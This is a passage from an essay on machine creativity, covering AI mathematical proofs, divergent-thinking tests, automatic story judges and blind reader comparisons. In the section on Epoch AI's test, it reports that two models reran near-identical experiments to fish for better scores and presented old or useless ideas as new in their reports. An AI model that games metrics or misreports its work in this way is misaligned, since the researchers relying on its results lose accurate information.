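The measure is most useful for comparing writers, because the same search can be run on a novelist's text and an LLM's. It is much less useful for deciding whether either is creative. A story that borrows its whole plot but paraphrases every sentence scores highly, and so does a page of nonsense. Finding no match also does not prove that a phrase is new, since many books are not on the web.

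Searching existing text for an LLM's phrases can show that it copied them, but cannot show that its ideas go beyond familiar ones, which is the more interesting question.

### Inside the style or beyond it

Franceschelli and Musolesi (2026), in *On the Creativity of AI Agents*, make that charge in Boden's terms. They separate "functionalist" creativity, which observers can see in the product, from "ontological" creativity, which depends on the process and the maker. They think LLM agents lack the ontological kind because they have no motivation of their own, do not keep learning from experience, and do not act intentionally. But they grant that the products can be valuable, new and surprising, and hold that agents already achieve combinational and exploratory creativity, though not yet transformational creativity.

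Franceschelli and Musolesi say that LLMs interpolate and extrapolate but do not yet hyperpolate. These terms come from the study of how systems generalise. Given a collection of limericks that differ in topic and rudeness, writing one that falls between two of them is interpolation, and writing one ruder than all of them is extrapolation. Hyperpolation would be dropping the rhyme scheme, which is the same in every limerick in the collection.

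Their main reason is the way an agent works. An agent is an LLM running in a loop. The model writes a step, a program carries it out with a tool such as a web search, and the result becomes part of the next prompt. Each step is a likely continuation of the text so far, so the agent follows the rules of the field as the model learned them. An agent can sometimes write new tools for itself, but the same LLM writes them, so Franceschelli and Musolesi expect these tools to fill gaps in the existing space without changing its boundaries.

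They also argue that LLMs can deduce new theorems from established premises and find patterns in examples, but cannot invent an original premise to make sense of experience. In their example from theoretical physics, GPT-5.2 simplified some expressions, found a pattern and proposed a general formula, which they count as extrapolation.

One weakness of the argument is the step from staying within human language to staying within a style. A geometer in 1800 could have written "Parallel lines may meet", an ordinary English sentence that broke the rules of geometry at the time. Language can express ideas that break the rules of any particular field, so a writer can break those rules using ordinary language.

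The other weak point is Franceschelli and Musolesi's own exception. They say an LLM cannot break with previous understanding unless fine-tuning has pushed it away from the patterns it learned from people. But they also say developers commonly train models further with rewards for properties such as correctness. A model rewarded for correct answers, however oddly it reaches them, is no longer just a model of what people tend to write, so the exception may cover most of the systems that matter.

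In April 2026, Franceschelli and Musolesi acknowledged that nobody knows how to test for transformational creativity, and that a test may be impossible. They suggest watching for events instead, such as an agent starting an unprecedented artistic style or inventing a new geometry. Mathematical results from the following months are possible examples.

### The mathematical results

On 6 October 2026 OpenAI published papers by an unreleased model on hundreds of open problems. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) counts 722 papers on 372 problems, out of about 4,000 the model attempted. OpenAI claimed full solutions to 63% of the 372 and special cases of another 27%. Four days after the release, 42% had a complete proof in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. By then OpenAI had withdrawn three proofs, and 14 others had needed repairs.

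The theorem that best tests the recombination argument is the Unique Games Conjecture, which Subhash Khot proposed. The conjecture is roughly that a certain problem about satisfying many constraints at once can be extremely hard even when a poor approximation is enough, according to Quanta Magazine's *As AI Closed In on ‘Unique Games’ Proof* (2026). OpenAI's model proved it, and the proof has a Lean certificate.

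In *The Mathocalypse*, the computer scientist Aaronson (2026) published text messages about the proof from his wife, Dana Moshkovitz, who had worked towards proving the conjecture for as long as he had known her. Proofs in this area rely on codes, which spread a solution out so that a checker can test it by reading only a few symbols. Standard codes include the "long code" and the "short code". Moshkovitz wrote that the model's proof uses neither and "invents a completely new bizarre code with a noise test". She called it "alien craziness".

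Her opinion is better evidence of originality than any phrase search, because a specialist can recognise a borrowed idea even when it has been reworded. But it was a first impression, from messages she sent on the night of the release. She found the paper "horribly written" and needed an AI's help to get through it. She thought there might still be a proof with a more natural code.

A proof like this does not fit the distinction between deducing from premises and inventing them. A computer can confirm every step by deduction, but deduction does not determine which of the endless possible codes to define, so someone or something had to come up with this one.

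Whether the new code is transformational is less clear. Codes were already the usual tool, Khot had already posed the conjecture, and the standard of proof stayed the same. In Boden's terms, the code could be an unusual addition to an existing conceptual space or a change to the space itself, depending on what other researchers build with it. Franceschelli and Musolesi could reasonably call it extrapolation, but they would then have to say the same of most celebrated human proofs, which also settle an old question by the accepted rules.

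The work on matrix multiplication tests whether an LLM can go against the opinion in its training text. Multiplying two square tables of numbers with n rows in the usual way takes about n³ multiplications. Volker Strassen lowered the exponent to about 2.81 in 1969, and by 2024 researchers had lowered it to about 2.371. It cannot fall below 2, since the answer has n² entries, and many researchers expected the lowest possible exponent to be 2. OpenAI's model contradicted that expectation by proving that it is 9/4, or 2.25.

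Maier (2026), in *Matrix Multiplication Has an Exponent of 9/4, OpenAI Claims, and Not 2*, describes both halves of the result. The faster method, from early October, builds on Strassen's own theory of tensors and on how polynomials multiply. Aaronson says the approach is completely different from the one behind the previous record, and several mathematicians have since proved the same bound themselves. In November the model proved that no method can do better. The proof assumes that a better method exists and shows that using it repeatedly would compress certain networks, which test whether the words in a list are all different, below the minimum size set by another theorem. Connecting matrix multiplication to finding duplicates in a list is combinational creativity of a high order, and the path between the two ideas is intelligible, as Boden requires.

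AI has also helped find a mathematical object that an influential 1996 paper had declared impossible, Quanta Magazine reports. People had failed to find it before, arguably because of that paper, which mathematicians now think was wrong.

Some of the results look more like ordinary recombination. Roman Sauer, one of the mathematicians in Proofs and Prompts' *100+ reactions to 100+ solutions* (2026), has a favourite trick of replacing a geometric space with a certain object from a distant branch of mathematics. He found that the model had applied this trick to two problems that "could not be farther apart", and he called both solutions deeply creative.

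A result can also be important without being very original, so a prize for solving a problem is a poor guide to how new the idea was. In the same release the model proved the quasi-Riemann hypothesis, a large part of what the Riemann hypothesis implies about the distribution of prime numbers. Leech and colleagues quote a verdict of "nothing much" on its originality, since the paper containing the proof presents its contribution as making two existing methods compatible, although it also proves a new sieve (a tool for counting primes). Yet a mathematician in The Straits Times' *‘Breathtaking’, ‘devastating’: Mathematics reels after new OpenAI release* (2026) said that a human who had done this would have won "an instant Fields Medal, no questions asked".

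In November Anthropic's models, working with the mathematician Levent Alpöge, proved the Riemann hypothesis. Aaronson (2026) used the old label "stochastic parrots" ironically in the title *The stochastic parrots have apparently proved the Riemann Hypothesis*, and then had to explain the irony to indignant readers.

None of these is a clear case of transformation. Before the October release, Noam Brown of OpenAI said that the company's Astra model was not "building new branches of mathematics, or posing interesting new conjectures", according to The Algorithmic Bridge, a newsletter. The best candidate since then is a definition. Woit (2026), in *The Singularity*, reports that Alpöge announced proofs of a long list of major problems in number theory, said the key had been finding "the right definition", and expects mathematicians to revisit all their definitions as a result. A definition that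 reorganises a field would change the rules in Boden's sense, but Woit could not find Alpöge's definition published anywhere, so we cannot yet judge it.

### How much did people steer?

*OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems* (Dent, 2026) reports the company's statement that most of the results came from a single prompt to a single agent. OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* puts the average result at the equivalent of about three hours of thinking by ChatGPT Pro. That leaves little room for a mathematician to feed the model its best ideas along the way, in which case the credit for the originality would be the mathematician's.

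But a single prompt can contain a good hint, and Leech and colleagues point out that OpenAI published the prompts for only ten of the proofs. They also note that the quasi-Riemann result did not come from the standard procedure. Humans were more involved in the work on the Riemann hypothesis. Zvi Mowshowitz (2026), in *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*, quotes Alpöge's account of guiding the approach until "Claude far outpaced me near the finish line" (Claude is Anthropic's model).

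People also chose the problems. Franceschelli and Musolesi quote Albert Einstein and Leopold Infeld, who thought formulating a problem is often "more essential than its solution". They add that the most creative LLM outputs so far have come from careful prompting, and vague prompts tend to produce slop. They made the same argument earlier about poems on mathematical theories, where the surprising idea was the user's.

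The objection that people posed the problem is weaker here, since nobody thinks less of Andrew Wiles for proving in the 1990s a theorem that Fermat had posed in the seventeenth century. It seems fair to say that the model has shown creativity in solving problems but not yet in posing them. Even that distinction is a little blurred. *OpenAI's AI Quietly Solved a 1970s Maths Problem* (Faisal, 2026) reports that two outside mathematicians found the solution to another old problem inside the matrix paper. Nobody had asked for that solution, though the model had proved it only as a step towards 9/4.

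### A test that the models failed

An experiment from the same month suggests the opposite. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes how the research group Epoch AI asked two models, GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5, to invent a new method for the training that follows pretraining. Epoch AI compared their work with a method that people had recently published and neither model had seen, in which an AI teaches itself from its own mistakes. Each model had 3,000 hours of computing on specialised chips and no internet access.

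Sol's best method achieved 35% of the human method's gain on a generous reading, and 15% after the researchers accounted for how much it slowed training. Sol seems to have done this by copying earlier methods. Fable 5 achieved no real improvement. Both models reran nearly identical experiments to get a better score by chance, and Fable 5 described its reruns as "purely to fish for better checkpoints". Their reports presented old or useless ideas as new.

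This is what we would expect if the recombination argument is right. But it is only one task, and better models were available by the time the results came out. The comparison was also with a published success. Most human researchers who tried to invent a training method in the same period presumably did no better than Sol, and we never hear about them.

The training text of two newer models, GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1, probably included the human method, but neither model matched its results. The difficulty was therefore in making the idea work as well as in having it.

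Differences in feedback probably explain much of the contrast with mathematics. A faulty proof fails as soon as a computer checks it, and a failed attempt costs little. Machine learning experiments are slow and expensive, and a useless method can look good by luck.

### From proofs to poems

If training on existing text confined a system to what that text already contains, it would do so in mathematics as well as in poetry. The new code and the unexpected 9/4 are therefore good evidence against the recombination argument as a general claim. A critic can still defend it for literature, but has to explain what makes literature different.

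The most important of several plausible answers is that nobody can check a poem's quality as they can check a proof. OpenAI's model failed to produce a publishable result on about nine in ten of the problems it attempted, but this did little harm because mathematicians and computers can find the bad proofs and discard them. A search that can discard its failures is free to try strange ideas. A program can check that a sonnet rhymes and scans, but not whether it is any good. Franceschelli and Musolesi make a similar point about agents that improve themselves, which depend on tests of their own success that are hard to find in creative fields.

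The same difference affects training. Developers can reward a model for a correct proof however peculiar it looks. For a poem, they usually base the reward on a prediction of what human raters would prefer, and a peculiar poem may well score badly. This is a reason to expect machine verse to be more conventional than machine mathematics, and it may help explain why researchers find LLM writing homogeneous.

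A proof can also be correct even if it is badly written. Moshkovitz found the Unique Games paper almost unreadable, but its theorem is still true, and someone else can rewrite the argument and keep everything that matters. A poem's content can't be separated from its wording in this way, so a poem that is horribly written on purpose has to do it very skillfully to succeed.

Finally, a mathematician can usually say what would count as success before anyone starts. Aaronson says the October release most affects people who cared about "crisply-stated problems". A novelist rarely has such a problem, because much of the work is finding out what the book is about. That is closer to posing a problem than to solving one, and the evidence from mathematics is weakest on posing problems.

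People can partly make up for the lack of an automatic checker for poems. Someone who asks an LLM for fifty poems and keeps one is filtering its output, much as the proof checker Lean filters proofs, although two people doing this would probably keep different poems.

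## How do language models score on tests of creative thinking?

Psychologists have spent decades trying to measure creativity with short tests. Most of these tests measure divergent thinking, the ability to produce many varied ideas from one starting point. Thousands of people have taken them, and researchers can give them to an LLM unchanged. Researchers can then compare the scores of people and LLMs directly, provided that a score means the same thing for both.

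### Uses for a paper clip, and ten unrelated words

In the Alternative Uses Task, people think of as many uses as they can for an ordinary object, such as a paper clip. Raters count the uses (fluency), count the categories they fall into (flexibility), and work out how rare each use is among all the answers (originality). Originality scores therefore depend on who else took the test, and when. *Naming unrelated words predicts creativity* (Olson, Nahas and colleagues, 2021) notes that using a paper clip to change the card in a smartphone was a rare answer ten years earlier but had become one of the most common.

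Olson and colleagues designed the Divergent Association Task to avoid this problem. Participants name ten nouns that are as different from each other as possible, which takes most of them about a minute and a half. A program keeps the first seven valid words and looks them up in GloVe, which represents each word as a list of numbers based on the company it keeps in billions of web pages. If we treat each list as an arrow, words from similar contexts point in similar directions. The distance between two words is 1 minus the cosine of the angle θ between their arrows, and the score is the average distance multiplied by 100:

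score = 100 × average of (1 − cos θ) over all pairs of words

One list that Olson and colleagues print contains "bag", "bee", "shoes" and "tree". The distances between the six pairs of these words, multiplied by 100, are as follows.

| Pair | Distance |
|---|---|
| bag, shoes | 50 |
| bee, tree | 59 |
| bag, tree | 73 |
| bag, bee | 77 |
| shoes, tree | 80 |
| bee, shoes | 86 |

The six distances add up to 425, so these four words would score the average, about 71. The full list also had "burger", "feast" and "office", and its 21 pairs give a score of 78, which is close to the average score. A list of seven body parts scores 50, while "hippo", "jumper", "machinery", "prickle", "tickets", "tomato" and "violin" score 95. Scores almost never exceed 100.

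The score doesn't measure whether the words are useful, so it covers only the originality half of the standard definition of creativity. A program that picked nouns at random from a dictionary would probably do quite well, because most nouns have little to do with each other. People find the task harder because each word they think of tends to suggest a related one. According to the *Frequently asked questions* on the test's website, the task measures "only a sliver" of creativity.

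### Average people and the best people

Early comparisons favoured language models. In *The current state of artificial intelligence generative language models*, Hubert, Awa and Zabelina (2024) gave three tests of divergent thinking to 151 people and to GPT-4, and found GPT-4 more creative on all three.

The method probably accounted for some of GPT-4's lead. An LLM can list dozens of uses for a shoe without getting bored, and someone who gives more answers has more chances to give a rare one. Hubert and colleagues allowed for this by cutting GPT-4's list down to the number of answers each person gave, but only after GPT-4 had written as many as it could. *Evaluation of Large Language Models as Tools, Models, and Partners* (Huang, Liu and Yang, 2026) compares this with a study that limited the AI's answers in advance and found a lead several times smaller. The studies also differed in other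 ways, so the comparison is only suggestive.

In a much larger comparison, published in *Nature Human Behaviour* in 2026, Dawei Wang, Haipeng Shen and their colleagues collected Divergent Association Task answers from about 10,000 people on four continents, and 200,000 answers from various AI platforms. According to HKU Bulletin's *Beating the Bot* (2026), both groups averaged about 79, but people's scores ranged from around 35 to 95, while the models' ranged only from 70 to 85.

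The lowest human scores are less informative than the highest, because Olson and colleagues say that scores under 50 often come from people who misunderstood the instructions and named opposites, such as day and night. The models' best answers scored about ten points below the best human ones, even though the models had about twenty times as many attempts.

Shen told HKU Bulletin that it made sense for LLMs to match the human average, since they learn from human data. This explanation would be more convincing if the models' scores had also varied as much as people's, because a program that imitated people faithfully would sometimes score 40 and sometimes 95.

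In an earlier version of the work, *A preliminary, large-scale evaluation of the collaborative potential*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2024) told models to take the test as if they were Leonardo da Vinci, Marie Curie or Steve Jobs, and the models' scores fell. After repeated instructions to think more creatively, the models began to produce fake solutions.

*Divergent creativity in humans and large language models* (Bellemare-Pepin, Lespinasse and colleagues, 2026) compared 100,000 people with models released up to June 2025. Several leading models beat the average person, but none matched the average of the more creative half of the people.

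That comparison is slightly unfair to the models. Bellemare-Pepin and colleagues picked the top half of people using the same scores they then averaged, so the group includes some people who happened to have a good day, whereas they counted all of a model's answers. The best half of a model's lists would also have had a higher average. Luck explains only part of the top half's higher scores, though, since Olson and colleagues found a correlation of 0.73 between people's scores on two visits two weeks apart.

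Scores also depend on how researchers run the models. Bellemare-Pepin and colleagues raised GPT-4's average to 85.6, better than 72% of people, by raising the temperature, a setting that makes unlikely words more likely, so 85 is not a fixed limit. But because added randomness can raise the score, the test is a poor way to tell an apt unlikely word, as in "Sleep that knits", from an arbitrary one, as in "Sleep that butters".

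Larger models score higher, up to a point. Zhuo, Tong and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Language Models Show Diminishing Returns in Divergent Creativity*, tested 35 models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, and found that the gains shrank as models grew. Their fitted curve peaks at roughly 100 billion weights and then falls. I would not read much into the downturn, because the kind of curve they fitted has to turn somewhere and they had to rely on estimates of the sizes of OpenAI's and Anthropic's models. The flattening is better supported, since it remained when they left those models out.

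### One original answer, given a thousand times

The Divergent Association Task compares the words within a list, but not one list with another. If an LLM gave "hippo, jumper, machinery, prickle, tickets, tomato, violin" to everyone who asked, each answer would score 95, even though a thousand answers would contain only seven different words. Repeated answers can also score well on the Alternative Uses Task when researchers measure rarity against a sample of people. If nobody in the sample thought of a particular use for a brick, that use counts as original every time the model repeats it.

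In two studies, language models repeated the same words more often than people did. Bellemare-Pepin and colleagues found "ocean" in more than 90% of the lists by GPT-4-turbo, a later version of GPT-4, and "microscope" in 70% of GPT-4's. The word people chose most often, "car", was in 1.4% of their lists. Wang and Shen drew 1,000 words at random from the people's words in their own data and 1,000 from the models', and found 577 different words in the people's sample and 181 in the models'.

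This is why a user who sees one story can be impressed by an idea that an editor who sees a hundred a month is tired of. In Boden's terms, the idea may be P-creative for the user, but it is no longer H-creative once the model has given it to somebody else.

Stories written by LLMs also tend to resemble one another. Patel, Crossman and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLMs becoming similarly creative?*, cite work showing that LLMs reuse plot elements, which a search for copied phrases would miss. The same prompt also tends to produce texts of nearly the same length, so researchers who wanted a varied set of machine stories for the experiment on automatic judges described below had to tell the models to pick a random length.

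PsyPost reports a comparison in which different models' answers were more alike than different people's on every task, especially when the models came from the same company.

Patel and colleagues asked whether this is getting better or worse. They gave ten Alternative Uses objects and 100 open-ended requests from real users to 68 models released between March 2023 and July 2026. A separate program turned each answer into a list of numbers representing its meaning, much as GloVe does for words. The researchers then measured the distance between answers to the same prompt from models that different companies released at about the same time.

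On the Alternative Uses Task, the average distance fell from about 0.50 for the earliest models to below 0.40 for the latest. On the users' requests it fell only from about 0.34 to just above 0.32. To check that the trend did not depend on a few companies with many models, Patel and colleagues repeated the analysis 1,000 times, picking one model per company in each period, and the trend was downward in every run.

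Some of this convergence may be in presentation. The study treated a model's whole list of uses as one answer, so models that now write lists of similar length and layout could look more alike even if their ideas are no closer. The study also took only one answer per model to each prompt, and the paper says that checks on length and structure are still to be done.

Patel and colleagues conclude that LLMs are becoming less creative at open-ended tasks. This goes further than their data, because models could each become more inventive while growing more alike. Convergence does mean that a user who is tired of one company's ideas gains less than before by trying another company's model.

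In *Contemporary AI lacks the imagination to diverge or negate in science* (Evans, 2026), 6,749 scientists rated research ideas that LLMs had derived from the scientists' own papers. Ideas from models that answer directly clustered in a narrow "hivemind", but models that reason before answering explored a wider range. No model proposed a null hypothesis (that an effect does not exist) without prompting, whereas people did so more freely. Reasoning may therefore widen the range of ideas one model produces without making different companies' models differ from each other.

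The homogeneity of LLM output can carry over to the work of people who write with an LLM. Patel and colleagues describe an experiment by Anil Doshi and Oliver Hauser in which readers judged stories more creative and better written when the writers had received ideas from an AI, but those stories were also more similar to one another. McAuliffe (2026), in *Q&A*, reports a Penn State study that compared 68 pairs of people with 72 people who each worked with an AI. Those working with an AI produced more, but the human pairs' ideas were more diverse, and their advantage grew as they went on.

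### Can a program judge a story?

Reading thousands of stories takes people a long time, so many researchers use automatic judges. Some count features of the text, and others are LLMs that mark it. *The Limits of Automatic Evaluation of Creativity in Large Language Models* (Tutone, Franceschelli and Musolesi, 2026) tested both kinds.

In one study, researchers took 100 stories from a Reddit forum where people write fiction to a prompt, and had five LLMs, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, write 20 stories each to other prompts from the forum. Then 115 people rated the stories from 1 to 5 for creativity and ten related qualities, such as surprise and originality, without knowing who or what had written them. Another LLM, Llama 3.3, rated them on the same scales.

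Human raters gave the human stories an average of 3.16 for creativity and the machine stories 3.27, a gap that chance could easily explain. Llama gave all 100 machine stories full marks for creativity, and the human stories an average of 4.90. It rated the machine stories higher on all eleven qualities. Because Llama gave every machine story the same creativity score, those scores cannot distinguish more creative machine stories from less creative ones.

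Llama's marks for the human stories varied more, but they did not match people's marks well. Tutone and colleagues measured agreement with a rank correlation, which is 1 if two judges put the stories in the same order and about 0 if their orders are unrelated. The correlation between Llama's marks and people's was 0.23 for creativity and 0.01 for surprise. People's marks for creativity correlated with their marks for novelty, surprise and value, but Llama's correlated mainly with elaboration, or how much detail a story had.

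The feature counts did no better. The Creativity Index, which is based on Lu and colleagues' search for copied phrases, had a correlation of only 0.07 with people's creativity ratings.

Another common measure, perplexity, is *e* raised to the power of the average penalty per token, using the same penalty as in an LLM's training. It measures how unpredictable the text was for the model. If the model gave every token a probability of 0.9, the perplexity would be about 1.1. If it gave every token 0.01, the perplexity would be 100, as though the model had been choosing among 100 equally likely tokens each time. Readers tended to rate texts with higher perplexity as slightly less original, so they seem to want a surprising story told in fairly predictable sentences.

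Each story in the experiment had only about two ratings, and people often disagree about a story, so even an excellent automatic judge would not have matched the average ratings closely. Llama 3.3 is also older than the models whose stories it rated, and a stronger judge might have done better.

Translation may also have hidden some of the differences between the human and machine stories. More than nine in ten raters were native speakers of Italian, and raters could read the stories in English or Italian. Google's Gemini had translated the human stories, so anyone who read those in Italian was reading machine-generated prose.

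The survey of scientists supports the general finding on a larger scale. Evans reports that automatic judges, including the strongest models, agreed only weakly with the experts. But a small model trained on the scientists' ratings beat the strongest models by up to 27% and came close to the consistency of human peer reviewers. So a program can learn a particular group's taste from enough of its members' opinions, but it also learns their prejudices. These scientists preferred ideas that resembled their own.

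Automatic scoring also works better on short answers than on stories. Huang and colleagues found that in some studies LLM-based scores for divergent-thinking tests agreed closely with those of trained raters, at least in English. Judging whether "paperweight" is an unusual use for a brick is much easier than judging a story, where an odd detail on the first page may turn out to be essential to the ending.

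Weak automatic judges could also make models' writing more homogeneous. If developers train a model on scores from a judge like Llama, they will reward it for writing more like other models.

### What the scores predict in people

Psychologists designed these tests as a quick way to estimate creativity, which is slow and expensive to observe directly. According to one theory behind the Divergent Association Task, creative people's memories are organised in a way that makes it easier to link remote ideas. According to another, creative people are better at suppressing obvious associations. Either advantage should make it easier to name unrelated words, as the task requires.

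Even in people, Olson and colleagues found only a modest correlation, about 0.3 in the full samples of their first two studies, between scores on their test and originality on the Alternative Uses Task. Each therefore accounts for only about a tenth of the variation in the other. Researchers disagree about the link with achievement outside the laboratory. *The Role of Semantic Associations as a Metacognitive Cue* mentions several studies with moderate to large correlations between Alternative Uses scores and creative achievement in the arts and sciences, but Tutone and colleagues consider it unproven, for people as well as for AI, that divergent thinking goes with creativity.

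Even if people who do well on these tests are more creative, the same may not be true of LLMs, because the tests rely on whatever connects doing well on them to being creative in the human mind. Similarly, doctors can learn something about an old person's health from the strength of their grip, but not from the strength of a vice's grip.

An LLM's training text may also include material about the test. The classic tasks are older than any LLM, and much has been written about them online, including sample answers and advice on scoring. Developers of commercial models rarely disclose exactly what text they used, so Huang and colleagues advise treating the models' results on these tasks as upper limits. The website for the Divergent Association Task says that only a person's first attempt is valid, because seeing the distances makes it easier to raise the score. It also says that people can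 raise their scores with strategies such as choosing very rare words, which the researchers usually discourage with a four-minute limit. A model's training text may include that page, so it is unclear what would count as its first attempt.

The scoring method creates a subtler problem, because GloVe measures how often words appear in similar contexts on the web, which is largely what an LLM learns in training. A model has therefore learned something close to the data used to score its answers, even if it has never read about the test. Models that fully exploited this should score far above 79, but those in Wang and Shen's data did not. Bellemare-Pepin and colleagues also showed that models score higher when asked for words that differ from one another than when asked for any ten words, so they do respond to the task.

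Researchers can reduce the problem in the Alternative Uses Task by using new objects, or by testing a model on items written after its training ended, as Huang and colleagues recommend. This is harder with the Divergent Association Task because it has only one question.

Better evidence would be a link between a model's test scores and the quality of its writing. To look for one, Bellemare-Pepin and colleagues had three models write haikus, film synopses and very short stories. GPT-4, which had the highest test score, beat GPT-3.5 on all three, and the human-written comparison samples beat both. But the study scored the writing by the distance in meaning between its words, which is close to what the test itself measures. Tutone and colleagues measured the distance between a story's sentences instead, and found that stories with greater distances tended to get slightly lower marks for creativity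 from human readers. A model could therefore do well on both of Bellemare-Pepin's measures by writing stories that jump about, even if readers found them worse.

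## Do readers prefer machine-written literature when they do not know its source?

Researchers can test whether people like a piece of writing by showing readers a human text and a machine text without telling them which is which. This is more direct than using creativity tests or automatic judges, neither of which is a good guide to what readers like. Blind comparisons suit the product-first view, because readers have only the text to judge.

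In 2024 Brian Porter and Edouard Machery published a well-known comparison of this kind, summarised in *The AI-Fiction Paradox* (Elkins, 2026). Readers were more likely to think a poem was written by a person if it came from GPT-3.5 than if it came from a canonical poet. They also rated the GPT-3.5 poems higher on several qualities, including rhythm and beauty. The readers were not experts, so the result left open whether people trained in literature would agree.

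### Imitating fifty authors

*Readers Prefer Outputs of AI Trained on Copyrighted Books* (Chakrabarty, Ginsburg and Dhillon, 2025) tested both kinds of reader. The researchers recruited 28 writers, nearly all students or graduates of leading American Master of Fine Arts programmes in creative writing. Doctoral students in English helped the researchers choose 50 acclaimed authors, including Virginia Woolf, Han Kang and George Saunders. Three of the writers imitated each author in an excerpt of up to 450 words. The writers earned $75 per excerpt and had no deadline.

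The instructions contained 20 passages by the author, a description of the author's style and a detailed summary of what happens in another of the author's passages. The writer had to write that passage afresh. Three LLMs (GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro) received the same instructions. This prompting condition produced 150 pairs of excerpts, each with one by a person and one by a machine.

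The researchers also bought the complete works of 30 living authors as e-books and cut them into passages of 250 to 650 words. They had GPT-4o summarise each passage, then fine-tuned a separate copy of GPT-4o for each author to turn the summaries back into the passages. They excluded the passage that the MFA writers had worked from from the training data. Each fine-tuned model wrote one excerpt, which the researchers paired with each of the three human excerpts for that author, making 90 pairs.

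The judges were the 28 MFA writers, who never judged their own work, and 516 college-educated British and American readers recruited online. To judge quality, they chose the better written of the two excerpts. To judge style, they also read the real author's passage and chose the excerpt that better captured the author's voice.

Chakrabarty and colleagues report the results as odds ratios. Suppose readers choose the machine's excerpt three times out of four. The odds of choosing it are then 3 to 1, and the odds of choosing the human excerpt are 1 to 3. Dividing 3 by ⅓ gives an odds ratio of 9. A ratio of 1 means that readers had no preference, and a ratio below 1 means that they preferred the human excerpts. If p is the share of choices that went to the machine, the ratio is

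odds ratio = (p / (1 − p))²

Squaring makes the ratios look more dramatic than the underlying choices. The table shows the reported ratios and the approximate shares this formula implies.

| Readers and question | Prompting: odds ratio | Machine's share | Fine-tuning: odds ratio | Machine's share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Experts, style | 0.16 | 29% | 8.16 | 74% |
| Experts, quality | 0.13 | 27% | 1.87 | 58% |
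| General readers, style | 1.06 | 51% | 16.65 | 80% |
| General readers, quality | 1.82 | 57% | 5.42 | 70% |

Experts clearly disliked the prompted models' writing, while general readers already thought it slightly better written than the human excerpts. After fine-tuning, both groups preferred the machine's writing for both style and quality, though experts preferred its quality by only about 58 to 42. Across authors, fine-tuning raised the machine's share of preferences by a median of 34 percentage points for style and 13 for quality. Training on an author's books seems to have taught the models mainly to sound like that author.

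The fine-tuning result is also based on only 30 machine-written excerpts, each used in three pairs. With more readers, we could be surer of what people think of those 30, but we would still know little about how good another 30 would be.

### Detection and cost

Leading AI detectors flagged 97% of the excerpts from prompted models as machine-written, but only 3% of those from fine-tuned models. Readers tended to like the prompted excerpts less when the detector rated them as more machine-like, and clichés accounted for part of this effect. Fine-tuning removed most of the clichés and most of the effect of detector ratings on readers' preferences.

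This makes the experts' verdict on the prompted models harder to interpret. Nobody told them which excerpts came from a machine, but people who teach writing may well recognise a chatbot's style, and some may have marked a text down because they guessed its source. The experiment cannot distinguish this bias from a dislike of clichés.

Detection has improved since then. *Frontier models need only one text* (2026) reports that the leading general-purpose LLMs recognise machine prose about as well as specialised detectors, and can often name the company whose model wrote it. The study's texts came from 34 models by 11 developers, so the result may not apply to models fine-tuned on a single novelist.

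Fine-tuning a model and generating 100,000 words with it, enough for a novel, cost a median of $81 per author. At the experiment's rate of pay, the MFA writers would have earned $25,000 for the same number of words. Chakrabarty and colleagues point out that the $81 buys only raw text, which somebody would still have to steer and edit into a book. The $25,000 is based on the researchers' rate for short exercises rather than on what publishers pay for novels.

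Chakrabarty and colleagues argue that such models could take sales from living authors, and that American copyright law should not treat fine-tuning a model on one author's books to imitate that author as fair use. The experiment only partly supports this, because readers were not spending money and did not know a machine had written one of the excerpts.

### One experiment, two papers

*Can Good Writing Be Generative?* (Chakrabarty and Dhillon, 2026) reports that experts preferred human writing in 82.7% of cases when the AI was prompted, and AI writing in 62% of cases after fine-tuning. This is almost certainly the same experiment as the first study rather than a second one confirming it. Both papers describe 28 MFA writers, the same 50 authors, and the same 150 and 90 pairs, with three experts judging each pair. The only clear difference is the number of general readers, which is 131 in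 this paper and 516 in the current version of the other.

The experts' percentages differ from those in the table because Chakrabarty and Dhillon count majority votes. A pair counts as a human win whether two or all three experts preferred the human excerpt. The majority votes also show that the table's ratio of 0.16 for style is not the plain odds of choosing the machine. Those odds would give the machine 14% of the individual votes, but it won the majority vote on style in 28% of the prompted pairs, which required at least 19% of the individual votes.

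The companion paper's main contribution is its evidence about how people judged, since each judge had to explain every choice. General readers tended to praise excerpts for flowing well or being easy to follow. One asked why the sentences in an imitation of David Foster Wallace, who is famous for very long sentences, were "so unbearably long". Experts wrote longer explanations (126 words on average, against 79) and quoted particular lines more often. They discussed, for example, the narrator's point of view or whether an image served the theme.

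The experts also agreed with one another far more than the general readers did. Kappa, a measure of agreement, is 0 if judges agree only as often as expected by chance and 1 if they always agree. On quality, kappa was between 0.41 and 0.67 for the experts and between 0.07 and 0.22 for the general readers. One general reader's preference is therefore a very poor predictor of another's. The group's average can still be reliable, because at least 19 general readers judged each pair of excerpts in the larger sample.

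The experts' agreement shows that they were responding to something in the texts, which the fine-tuned models had learned to produce. It does not prove that the experts were right, since they had similar training. One of them said that the MFA pushes people to write "in this very specific and sort of odd way", and another thought the homogenising voice of AI was "not different from the homogenizing impulse of American MFA programs".

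### Writers who had chosen the machine

Some weeks after the judging, Chakrabarty interviewed 21 of the 28 writers and told them what they had chosen. Each had received a list of 15 pairs. In ten, a judge had preferred a machine's excerpt to the writer's own, and in the other five, the writer had preferred a machine's excerpt to another student's.

One writer was "pretty horrified" and had expected to be better at spotting AI writing. Another had felt confident about an imitation of Roxane Gay, an author the writer admires, and now doubted "my own grasp over language". A third had expected clichés but found "a competent writer who is sometimes kind of funny and understands irony". Several questioned their own standards. One of them admitted looking mainly for readability and perhaps choosing what was easier over what was newer.

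These reactions are vivid, but the writers were shown only comparisons they had lost. Even a writer who had beaten the machine in most comparisons would have seen ten losses, so we cannot tell from the interviews how the writers would have reacted to a fair summary of the results.

After the news, several writers said that the value of writing lies outside the finished text. One distinguished writing for publication and money from writing as "a way of seeing or a way of thinking", which AI would take away. These writers moved towards the process-first view just after comparisons of finished texts had stopped favouring them. That could be a defensive reaction, or they may always have believed it and had no need to say so while good prose was reliable evidence of a person's effort.

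### Vauhini Vara against her own imitation

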